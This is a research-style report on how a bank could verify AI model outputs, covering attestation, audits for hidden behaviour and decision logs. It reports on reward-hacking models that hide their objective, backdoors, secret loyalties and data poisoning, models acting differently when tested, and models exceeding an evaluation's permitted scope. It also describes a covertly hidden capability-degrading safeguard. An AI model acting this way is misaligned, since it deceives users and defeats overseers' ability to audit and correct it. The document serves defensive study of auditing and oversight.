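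In this simple version, the bank has to see A, which in a language model would be the secret weights. Zero-knowledge systems keep the weights hidden by applying related random checks to commitments. They have to cover every step of the model, including steps that are much harder to check than multiplication. Because these systems generally work in whole numbers, the host rounds the model first. The proof applies to the rounded version, so the contract should name that version.

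The bank still has to trust the underlying cryptography, the verifying program and the developer's claim that the commitment belongs to the model in the contract. These are mild assumptions, and the obstacle is the computation needed to produce the proof. According to Ansari, researchers have demonstrated such proofs for small models, but for the largest models the delay and computing cost are orders of magnitude beyond what would be commercially viable. If the bank could tolerate a one-minute wait per application, a delay two orders of magnitude longer would be 100 minutes, and one three orders longer would be almost 17 hours.

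Researchers are trying to reduce the computing power that proofs require, and Ansari mentions two approaches. One is to prove only selected parts of the computation, which leaves the rest unproved. The other is to combine proofs with protected hardware, which again requires some of the trust in chip makers that proofs were supposed to make unnecessary.

### A certificate for each answer

Attestation, as described so far, convinces the bank at the moment it connects. The applicant may dispute the refusal a year later, when the server is gone and the only evidence of the check is the bank's word. A per-output certificate would provide lasting evidence about one answer. As Ansari defines it, the certificate binds the output to the input, the weights and the configuration of the protected hardware, and anyone with the developer's public commitment to the model can verify it.

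For the loan refusal, the protected environment would hash the complete prompt and the draft letter, add the hash of the weights and its own measurement, and sign all of it. A court-appointed expert could later hash the bank's stored copy of the prompt and check whether it matches. This works only if the bank has kept the prompt unchanged, since even one missing space changes the hash. If the clerk edited the letter before sending it, the final version would not match the certificate, which would separate the model's draft from the clerk's edits.

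Like attestation, the certificate depends on trusting the chip maker. Hashing a few pages of text and signing the result should add very little overhead to running the model on protected hardware. Even so, Ansari found no major provider that offers such certificates. The nearest products are the signatures that Anthropic and Google attach to blocks of a model's reasoning, but these do not cover the whole path from input to answer.

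### How close these tools are to use

Ansari rated twenty governance mechanisms, including these three, on a four-point scale. A mechanism gets the top rating, "currently deployable", if a major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. "Near-term" means the technology exists but needs two or three years of integration or scaling up. "Requires R&D" means key components are missing and may take five to ten years, and "speculative" means the mechanism exists only as an academic idea. The evidence, as of 22 May 2026, came from research papers and from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter survey of Amazon. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

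The fifteen mechanisms with the top readiness rating include usage metering, rate limits and output filters. Attested inference is near-term, while zero-knowledge proofs and per-output certificates require R&D. Most of the mechanisms that are ready therefore help a host control and record its own service, while the tools that would let a customer check the host's claims about what ran are not ready yet.

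The top rating, "deployable", is also easier to earn than it sounds, because it covers only the underlying technology, not a complete control. For example, reports of capability tests have this rating although no provider signs the results cryptographically.

Ansari attributes the limited availability of attested inference to product decisions, not missing technology. Google rents out protected machines but does not offer attestation for its Gemini models through its standard interface, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents such a service. A bank could therefore rent protected hardware and run an open model on it, but it could not buy an attested answer through the standard interface of any of the four providers.

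Against Ansari's twelve kinds of adversary (four roles at three levels of capability), the three tools rate as follows:

| Mechanism | Readiness | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested inference | Near-term | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Requires R&D | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Per-output certificates | Requires R&D | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

No mechanism is rated adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Attested inference is one of three rated partial, because such a state cannot easily forge a chip's signature but might be able to compromise the manufacturer's keys. Zero-knowledge proofs are rated inadequate because nobody sells them yet. If they worked at scale, a valid proof from a hostile state would be as convincing as one from an honest host, though the state could decline to provide one.

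Some of the adversary ratings are hard to understand. Attested inference is rated adequate against a dishonest deployer of medium capability but not against one of low capability, even though anything that stops the stronger adversary should stop the weaker one.

In the small reliability check, the second rater was one step more cautious on the two mechanisms, out of seven, where the raters disagreed. Cohen's kappa expresses agreement between raters relative to chance:

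κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The observed agreement was five out of seven, or 71%. Ansari reports a plain kappa of 0.53, which implies a chance agreement of about 39%. The weighted kappa, which Ansari chose in advance, gives partial credit for near misses and comes to 0.74. Ansari acknowledges that these figures are fragile with only seven mechanisms. One more disagreement would have cut the plain kappa to about 0.3 if chance agreement had stayed the same. The second rater checked only readiness, so the adversary ratings rest on Ansari's judgement alone.

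### The same weights in a different system

Even if the bank could prove that the contracted weights produced the refusal, the host could still have changed the outcome, because the model is only one component of the system customers deal with. The host can add a line to the prompt, use a router to send some applications to a different model, or add a filter that blocks or rewrites the model's answers.

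Other methods change the computation without changing the weights file. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the host adds to the model's internal state while it runs, to shift its behaviour. The host replaces the state h with h + αv, where v is the direction of the shift and α is its strength. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on instead of changing the whole model. In one common form, the host replaces a weight matrix W with W + UV during the run, where U and V are much smaller matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the add-on has rank 8 (U has 8 columns and V has 8 rows), the add-on has about 65,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W. The host can switch the add-on on for one request and off for the next without changing the hash of the original file.

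An auditor who compared only the hashes of the weights would conclude that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were identical, even though the systems around the weights differ. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two products have the same weights, but Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer tasks, Mythos scored 88% and Fable 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable's attempts, a safeguard triggered and the older Claude Opus 4.8 finished the task.

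### Claude Fable's hidden safeguard

Anthropic released Fable on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. One paragraph of the card announced a new kind of safeguard, aimed at customers who used Fable to develop frontier language models, for example by building training infrastructure. Anthropic has since replaced the paragraph, but Willison (2026), a programmer's blog post from the day after the release, quotes it. When Fable detected a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, it openly passed the request to another model. It would still answer requests about frontier AI development, but less well, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". The methods were prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

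Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers whose systems might be as risky as its own but less well protected. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and the company describes the safeguard as a way to enforce that rule against those most willing to break it.

Researchers and developers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. The critics mainly argued that a tool should either do what a user asks or make clear that it won't. By 10 June, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

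In a statement quoted in Willison (2026), a follow-up post, Anthropic explained its original choice to hide the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner, with few false alarms. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but it would justify hiding almost any safeguard a company wanted to release quickly.

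Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. In the company's apps, a flagged request now goes to the latest Opus model and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal with a reason or, if they have opted for automatic fallback, a response that records the switch. The revised card also confirms that the initial version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

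A test based on averages would have had almost no chance of finding the hidden version. If 0.03% of requests are handled differently, the q² rule leaves less than a ten-millionth of the full signal. An auditor who suspected this safeguard could have sent many requests about AI training, but would have needed an unrestricted copy of the model for comparison. The public found out because Anthropic disclosed the policy.

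### System specs

Several developers publish a model spec, which sets out how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's spec as a public reference point for understanding and criticising its approach. Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution, under which Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short.

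Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the hidden safeguard plausibly went against this commitment, even though Anthropic had trained the model to honour it. Forethought also considers such interventions in the system around a model much easier to hide than a change in training. A company can introduce and withdraw them quickly, and can limit them to a demographic group or even one person. Governments might press companies to use them, as some have pressed social media platforms over what people see. In the bank's case, a host could weaken the model's analysis only for applicants from certain postcodes.

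Forethought proposes that developers replace model specs with system specs. A developer could either declare that its existing spec applies equally to every deployment or write a separate one about how the whole system behaves. The lending service's system spec might list the models that may answer, the conditions for switching between them, any text the host adds to prompts, and the notice customers get when a safeguard intervenes.

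Forethought also asks companies to pledge that they will not use undisclosed interventions that alter answers under certain conditions. Taken literally, that pledge would have permitted Fable's safeguard, because Anthropic had disclosed it, though only in a long document. Forethought therefore adds that disclosures must be prominent. Employees who discovered a breach could then reasonably blow the whistle. Forethought acknowledges that such pledges offer fairly weak protection and expects third-party verification to follow.

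Experience with model specs suggests that publishing a system spec would not be enough. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds that evidence of whether models follow their specs can be patchy, partly because some promised behaviours have no clear test. A developer could also respond to criticism by rewriting the spec instead of changing the model. GovAI proposes that developers regularly publish adherence results, including results from after release. Testing a system spec would be even harder, because a conditional intervention stays inactive until a tester happens to meet its condition.

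### What attestation would have to cover

Attesting Fable's main weights would not have revealed the hidden safeguard, because all three methods leave those weights unchanged. To detect each method, the signed report would have to cover more than the main weights.

The report can expose a modified prompt only if it includes a hash of the exact text that entered the model, after all edits. If the host takes the hash when the request arrives, it will match the bank's copy even if the host's software adds a sentence afterward. The report can expose steering vectors and add-ons only if the measurements cover every number used in the computation and the rules for when to apply each one.

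If the bank encrypts its requests so that only the protected environment can read them, a router outside that environment cannot sort them by content, though it can still sort by customer, time of day or length. A classifier that reacts to the subject of a request would have to run inside the protected environment, where the hardware would measure it too. This is an advantage of attestation, but the host could undo it by letting the measured software download a list of triggers after it starts. To prevent this, the attestation report would have to cover such settings, or the software would have to refuse them. If the software can pass a request to a second model, the bank also needs evidence about that model.

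Even complete measurements are only hashes, which identify the software but don't show what it does. If the published version contains the code that degrades answers, every check will pass, because the host is running that version. Someone has to read the code and compare it with the system spec. Making the code public would allow this, but it would also show users how to get around the safeguards, which was part of Anthropic's reason for secrecy.

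An independent auditor could read the code in confidence and publish a list of approved measurements, which the bank's software would check automatically. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends roughly this kind of audit, with third parties verifying developers' claims through deep but secure access to non-public information. It defines four levels of assurance, from audits limited to a certain period up to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. A one-off audit would not suit interventions that a company can switch on and off within days. With attestation, any change to the measured software would produce a value missing from the approved list, so the bank would know at once that the auditor had not reviewed it. The drawback is that the host could not fix even a minor bug without waiting for approval or failing the bank's check.

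An auditor could not understand every part of the system by reading its code. The classifier that flags requests is usually itself a trained model, and its code gives little indication of what it will flag. The auditor would have to test it on many kinds of request and might still miss an important one.

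## Audits for hidden behaviour in a genuine model

Suppose the earlier checks show that the hardware's report is valid, the hash of the weights matches the developer's, and the host's code adds nothing to the prompt. The model could still have learned in training to refuse every application that contains a certain phrase. The bank therefore also needs evidence that the authentic model has no undisclosed behaviour, whether someone planted it or the model picked it up by accident.

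A matching hash is not evidence that a model is free of hidden behaviour, since a poisoned model has as valid a hash as a clean one. An auditor also cannot find the behaviour by reading the weights as a programmer reads code, because it is spread across billions of numbers rather than written down as a rule.

### Sabotage, bias, backdoors and loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne sort attacks on a model by what the attacker wants from it. The crudest is sabotage, which makes the model worse at its job, so that it might misread tables of debts. Sabotage is fairly easy to detect because the model's scores on ordinary tests fall. Systematic bias is also easy to detect, since it appears again and again without any special trigger, and an evaluator can find it by asking many questions on the sensitive subject. (Banerjee and Aarne have political bias in mind, and they warn that people disagree about what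 counts as neutral. A lender can measure how a model treats two groups and still face an argument over which differences are unfair.)

A backdoor makes a model behave normally until a trigger appears in its input. The trigger may be a phrase or a feature of the context, such as signs that a particular organisation is using the model. Backdoors are hard to detect because the trigger may never appear during an evaluation.

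A model with a secret loyalty advances the interests of a particular party, called the principal, without disclosing this to users or auditors. The model can do this without a fixed trigger. For example, a lending model loyal to a property company might slightly favour people buying that company's flats, but only in borderline cases, where the favour could pass unnoticed. Banerjee and Aarne regard secret loyalties as the worst long-term threat, though they judged that current models lacked the ability to scheme for anyone. Simpler versions are already possible. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, planted loyalties in open-weight models have escaped black-box audits. Kwon and colleagues also mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

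Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same paper, classifies such models by the range of situations that activate the behaviour and the range of actions the model may then take. A simple backdoor is narrow on both scales, and a full loyalty is broad on both. An auditor would probably miss them for different reasons. The auditor may never encounter the backdoor's trigger, but may see the loyal model favour the party it serves every day and mistake each instance for reasonable judgement.

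### How little poisoned data it takes

An attacker can add malicious documents to the huge amounts of public text that developers use to train models, without breaking into the developers' systems. This is called data poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number stayed about the same even though the largest model was more than twenty times the size of the smallest, and bigger models usually learn from more text. Today's leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, so applying the figure to them is an extrapolation.

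Developers filter their training data, but Banerjee and Aarne calculate that even a filter that removed 99.9% of poisoned documents would miss 250 out of 250,000. At 1,150 tokens each, those 250,000 documents would make up about 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. The calculation assumes that the filter never discards good text by mistake, which real filters do. Some poisoned data is even harder to catch. In one study they cite, an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

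### What auditors do

An auditor usually starts by probing the model's behaviour. In the loan case, that could mean sending pairs of files that differ in one detail and comparing the recommendations. Auditors also try to get a model to reveal what it normally conceals. They can force the first words of its answer and let it continue, or make it write the user's next message instead of its own. The second method can work because developers train a model to keep secrets when it answers as the assistant, and that training may not carry over to other roles.

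Auditors with access to the training data can also search it for text that would explain something odd they have noticed. Semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, makes this feasible for collections too large to read.

Auditors who have the weights can inspect the model's internal states. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller model that breaks these states down into "features", each of which tends to be active when the text involves some recognisable concept. If a feature for a certain employer is active whenever the lending model rejects an application, that feature may be causing the rejections. The auditor can test this by switching the feature off. If the rejections stop, that is much better evidence of a cause than the correlation alone.

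### Anthropic's blind exercise

These methods are hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of the hidden behaviours in real models. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise designed to avoid this problem. One group of researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to find out what it was.

The objective concerned reward models, which imitate human judges by scoring a language model's answers during training. The altered Claude had learned of 52 fictional flaws in reward models and tried to exploit them. One supposed flaw was that they gave high marks to any recipe containing chocolate, so it put chocolate in omelettes. It also exploited flaws that the researchers had never trained it to exploit, so they could be confident that it was pursuing high scores in general. It would not admit to any of this when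 asked.

After an open-ended investigation, the researchers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and for other behaviours with the same cause. Three of the four teams answered correctly, all by finding the small part of the training data that described the flaws. In the fastest team, one researcher found the key evidence in 90 minutes by searching sparse-autoencoder features. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed.

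The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* adds that this fourth team could only query the model, like most outside auditors. If so, it lacked both the weights and the data, and the exercise can't show which mattered more. Anthropic later found that a plain semantic search of the training data, using the fastest team's query, turned up the same documents, which suggests that access to the data mattered more. But when the query was the chocolate omelette recipe itself, semantic search found only other recipes, while the sparse autoencoder found features about reward-model flaws.

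Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the results of four teams. The exercise was also easier than a real audit, because the teams knew that something was wrong with the model and a small set of documents accounted for the whole problem. A real model that had become slightly harsh on self-employed applicants might have learned this from millions of documents, none of them suspicious.

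### A benchmark with 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. The behaviours include flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

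| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of an answer, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic testing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal states towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

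The helper model writes many varied prompts and runs them all. Without it, the top three tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. For instance, in two-thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue raw text, it never did so. Extra evidence could also mislead the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

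The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the agent identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who tested a method only on the easy models would greatly overestimate how well it works, and nobody knows which group real models resemble.

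One of the successes is encouraging because the hidden behaviour depended on a trigger. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the agent made certain versions of the model write the user's messages, those versions invented users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. The agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor could similarly ask the lending model to write loan applications and look for odd phrases that recur.

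I would still expect a real audit to do worse than these figures suggest.

The agent was told that every model had a hidden behaviour and was allowed ten guesses at what it was, whereas a real auditor has to decide whether there is anything to find. None of the 14 behaviours depends on an arbitrary password. However, Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model now available, and a better investigator might get better results with the same tools.

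### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose an auditor sends the lending model 3,000 test files and finds nothing wrong with any of the answers. If the model misbehaves on a share p of such files, the probability of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For n = 3,000, the bound is 0.1%. If the model misbehaved on more than one file in a thousand, the auditor would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing it. But a bank with a million applications a year could still send out 1,000 bad refusals without exceeding the bound.

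The bound applies only to files drawn in the same way as the test files. If the trigger phrase occurs in one real application in 100,000, a random sample of 3,000 real applications has about a 3% chance of containing it, and the auditor would need about 300,000 to raise that chance to 95%. If the trigger is a string of characters that an attacker made up, it occurs in no ordinary application, so a random sample of any size will miss it, but the attacker can still use it at any time.

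The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that the auditor recognises every failure. An auditor learns little more from 3,000 rewordings of the same 30 files than from the 30 files themselves. If the auditor notices only half of the bad answers, the bound doubles to 0.2%. If the model has a secret loyalty and each favour looks like a defensible decision, the auditor might notice almost none, and the bound would then be worthless.

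Auditors can improve their chances by searching for likely triggers instead of sampling at random, but then the 3/n formula no longer applies, because the tests don't represent ordinary use. Results in cryptography also imply that, under standard assumptions, no feasible number of queries can reveal certain backdoors.

### From "none found" to "none present"

An auditor who reports no hidden behaviour has not yet shown that there is none. To get from one to the other, the bank has to accept five premises:

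1. The auditor examined the same model that the host runs for the bank.
2. The audit covered the circumstances in which any hidden behaviour would appear.
3. The model behaved during the audit as it does in real use.
4. The auditor would have recognised the behaviour on seeing it.
5. The auditor was free to report it.

Attestation can support the claim that the host runs the audited weights, at least until the next update. The audit's coverage is much harder to establish. Ordinary sampling can cover common circumstances well, but no audit can try every possible trigger for hidden behaviour.

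The model may also behave differently when tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, among the main weaknesses of outside testing. Realistic loan files would make the test harder to detect, and a reasoning trace might show whether the model had detected it.

Auditors can fail to recognise a behaviour even when they have evidence of it. One model built by Sheshadri and colleagues became more excitable as a conversation went on. The summaries given to the auditing agent described this directly, but the agent mistook it for a tendency to please the user and gave the wrong answer.

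Since the bank can't be sure of all five premises, it should treat a clean audit as evidence that lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour. Suppose it initially puts that probability at 10%, and the audit would catch a hidden behaviour 58% of the time, the best average rate in *AuditBench*. If clean models always pass, a clean result lowers the probability to 0.042/(0.042 + 0.9), or about 4.5%. If the audit would catch only 22% of hidden behaviours, as on the hardest models, the probability falls only to about 8%. These detection rates come from a contest with different rules, so the numbers are only illustrative, but an audit with a low detection rate can't provide much reassurance, however carefully the auditor works.

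### How much access an auditor needs

Banerjee and Aarne argue that black-box testing is unlikely to uncover backdoors or secret loyalties, and that auditors should combine inspection of the weights with audits of the training data. The three best tools in *AuditBench* were all black-box, but this conflicts with their argument less than it seems to. The benchmark's behaviours appear in conversations that an investigator might plausibly start, whereas Banerjee and Aarne are worried about triggers that nobody would guess. The tools also require more control than a chat window offers, and a commercial service may not let customers force the start of an answer or write text outside the chat format. *AuditBench* does show that access to the weights is not enough if the auditor lacks good tools for reading them.

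Apollo Research, which has a commercial interest because it evaluates models, wants auditors to have the same access as employees. It argues that tests of a finished model come too late for problems that arise during development, and that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

Outside evaluators have usually had to accept more limited terms. When METR (2026), an independent evaluator, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked through an API, the interface that customers' software uses, though it could also see the model's raw reasoning. It signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. METR disclosed these terms at the top of its report, but readers still can't tell what an unapproved version would have contained.

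Companies have good reasons to be cautious about giving auditors access. Weights are valuable and easy to copy, so each additional person with access adds to the risk of a leak. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their data filters secret, because an attacker who knows how a filter works can write poison that gets past it. An auditor who inspects the filters would gain that knowledge. Testing can also go wrong. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models and another lab's had gone beyond the permitted scope of a security evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. These risks are good reasons to vet auditors and have them work on the company's premises and machines, but weaker reasons to withhold access altogether, since the company already trusts many of its employees with the same material.

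OpenAI is now trying an arrangement of this kind. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating, among other things, whether training gave models a reason to subvert their controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

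An auditor's terms affect whether it is free to report, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but considers it well short of the "employee-level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise.

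### Who hires the auditor

An auditor with full access may still have reasons to go easy on a company. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for being close to the effective altruism movement, a philanthropic community with a long-standing concern about AI risk.

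Government auditors would not depend on the companies for money, but the Foundation for American Innovation sees a different conflict of interest. In the United States, the agencies able to test models for secret loyalties all belong to the executive branch, which has great power over the companies and could itself want a model to favour it. The foundation proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office. That would help with loyalties to a president but do little for the bank, which is more likely to worry about loyalties to a supplier or a criminal.

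Six AI companies will choose their own auditors for now. On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that by 31 December each would set up its own team and engage an outside auditor to "monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The agreement sets dates for an accord they signed at the White House in September. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

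An audit of "model safety" could be broad or narrow. The internal controls that the companies promised are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which has nothing to do with how a model treats loan applicants. An auditor could assess those controls well without looking for a planted trigger. Before relying on such an audit, the bank would need to know which version of the model the auditor examined, whether the auditor saw the weights and training data, and what the company removed from the report.

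## Event logs and the reconstruction of a decision

An audit assesses a model rather than a single decision. When an applicant disputes a decision, someone has to work out what happened to the application, often months later and from records alone. A decision is traceable if a third party can establish afterwards what the system received, which version ran, what it returned and who acted on the result. An event log is the usual way to make decisions traceable.

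### When the log holds only the input and the output

Suppose the bank's log contains only the application form and the refusal letter. The applicant earns €3,000 a month and listed €900 in debt payments, which is 30% of income. The bank's limit is 40%, yet the letter gives high existing debt as the reason. From these two records, the model seems to have made a simple arithmetic error.

The lending software had fetched a credit report and attached it to the prompt. The report still listed a car loan costing €450 a month, which the applicant had already paid off. The loan brought the monthly payments to €1,350, or 45% of income, so the model applied the policy correctly to out-of-date data. The right response is to correct the credit report and reassess the application. If the bank relied on its log, it would complain to the host about a faulty model, and the applicant's next application would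 fail for the same reason.

The same two records are also consistent with other causes. The software supplier might have lowered the limit to 25% that week, the host might have cut the file short and lost a page about income, or the clerk might have overruled a recommendation to approve. To tell these causes apart, the bank needs a record of each step between the form and the letter.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Who has it first |
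|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Which model the host reported using | Host |
| Full prompt, including system prompt and later additions | What the model was asked to do, and with what information | Software supplier and host |
| Retrieved documents | Whether the data was current and about the right person | Software supplier |
| Settings, such as temperature | How much the answer could vary between runs | Software supplier or host |
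| Thresholds and rules | How the software turned an answer into a recommendation | Software supplier |
| Raw output, with any reasoning trace | What the model wrote before anyone changed it | Host |
| Edits to the letter | Which words came from staff or other software | Bank |
| The clerk's action | Who decided, when, and what they had in front of them | Bank |

The log needs the exact model version because hosts often let customers request a model by a general name that always points to the newest release. If the log records only the general name, the bank can't tell from it which model answered in March. Even an exact version number is only the host's claim, and the bank needs the earlier integrity checks to support it.

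Three companies initially hold these records, and their clocks may disagree by several seconds. If the lending software sends hundreds of applications a minute, timestamps alone aren't enough to match the host's entry to the bank's. A shared case number, attached to the request and copied into every log, makes it possible to match them.

The log needs to record the clerk's action in more detail than a ticked box. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends recording the named reviewer, their authority to decide, what triggers an intervention and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. For the loan, the log could also show whether the clerk opened the credit report, because a clerk who approved the refusal without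 opening it could not have noticed the old car loan.

### Retrieved sources and citations

The lending software may also search the bank's policy manual and add the passages that best match the application to the prompt. The log should then contain the search query, the version of each document and the exact text of the passages as they appeared in the prompt. A link to the manual is not enough, because if the bank revises the manual in March, a link in the record of a January refusal will lead to the March text.

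A citation in the letter can't replace the retrieval log. The model writes "see section 4.2 of our lending policy" one token at a time, like the rest of the letter, so it can cite a section that the software never retrieved or one that doesn't exist. The log shows whether section 4.2 was in the prompt, and a person can then read the section to check whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

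Even a correct citation may not have affected the outcome. The model may have refused because of the credit report and added a policy reference because refusal letters usually have one. An investigator can test this by running the request many times with section 4.2 and many times without it. If the refusal rate stays the same, the section probably made little difference.

Some software builds citations itself, using the identifiers of the passages it retrieved. This prevents references to documents that don't exist, but the model can still attach a real passage to a claim the passage doesn't support.

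### A hash chain with three entries

Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* suggests that companies ask whether their logs can survive tampering. One common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. Suppose the log of the refusal has three entries:

1. 14:02:05. Software sent application 7316 to model version 4.1.
2. 14:02:11. Model recommended refusal.
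3. 14:02:20. Clerk approved refusal.

Writing H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of text, the log stores these values:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ entry 3)

If someone later changes "4.1" to "4.2" in the first entry, its hash no longer matches h₁. Replacing h₁ with the new value makes h₂ wrong, and correcting h₂ makes h₃ wrong. The forger therefore has to recalculate every hash from the altered entry to the end.

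A computer can do that almost instantly, so a chain kept entirely by the bank is weak evidence that the bank hasn't altered the log. The evidence is much stronger if the bank lodges h₃ with someone else, such as a regulator or a timestamping service. The forged chain would then end in a different value from the one lodged, and anyone who compared the two would know the log had changed.

Deleting the end of the log is easier still. Entry 3 records that the clerk approved the refusal nine seconds after the recommendation appeared, which suggests that nobody read the file. If the bank deletes that entry, the remaining two form a valid chain ending in h₂, and only an outside copy of h₃ would reveal the deletion. The protection therefore depends on how often the bank lodges a hash. If it does so every evening, it can rewrite the day's entries before then without detection.

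A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. Suppose the software ran the application three times, got two approvals and a refusal, and logged only the refusal. The chain would still be valid and the lodged hash would still match. Records held by another company might expose the gap. If the host billed the bank for 10,400 requests in a month and the bank's log contains 10,000, someone has to explain the other 400. They may be harmless retries after network faults, but the bank can't know that without records of them.

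### Signed reasoning blocks

Anthropic and Google attach signatures to blocks of their models' reasoning. When a task takes several requests, the customer's software stores the reasoning and sends it back with the next request, and the service can use the signatures to check that nobody has altered it in between.

If the bank keeps such a block with its signature, it has fairly good evidence that the provider's service issued that text and that the text has not changed since. The bank could not have invented a more favorable trace after the applicant complained. But unless the signature also covers the prompt and the answer, it doesn't tie the reasoning to this application or this letter. The bank could have run the file several times and kept the trace it liked best. Unless the provider publishes a way to check the signature, an outside expert may also need the provider's help.

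The signature is no evidence that the reasoning is a true account of how the model reached its answer, which is a separate problem.

### Replaying the request

With a complete log, an investigator can send the same request again, but one new response can't establish whether the bank's records are accurate. Because the model picks its tokens at random, it may approve a request that it did originally refuse, and a second refusal doesn't prove that it refused the first time.

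Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, but small differences in arithmetic remain. Computers round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

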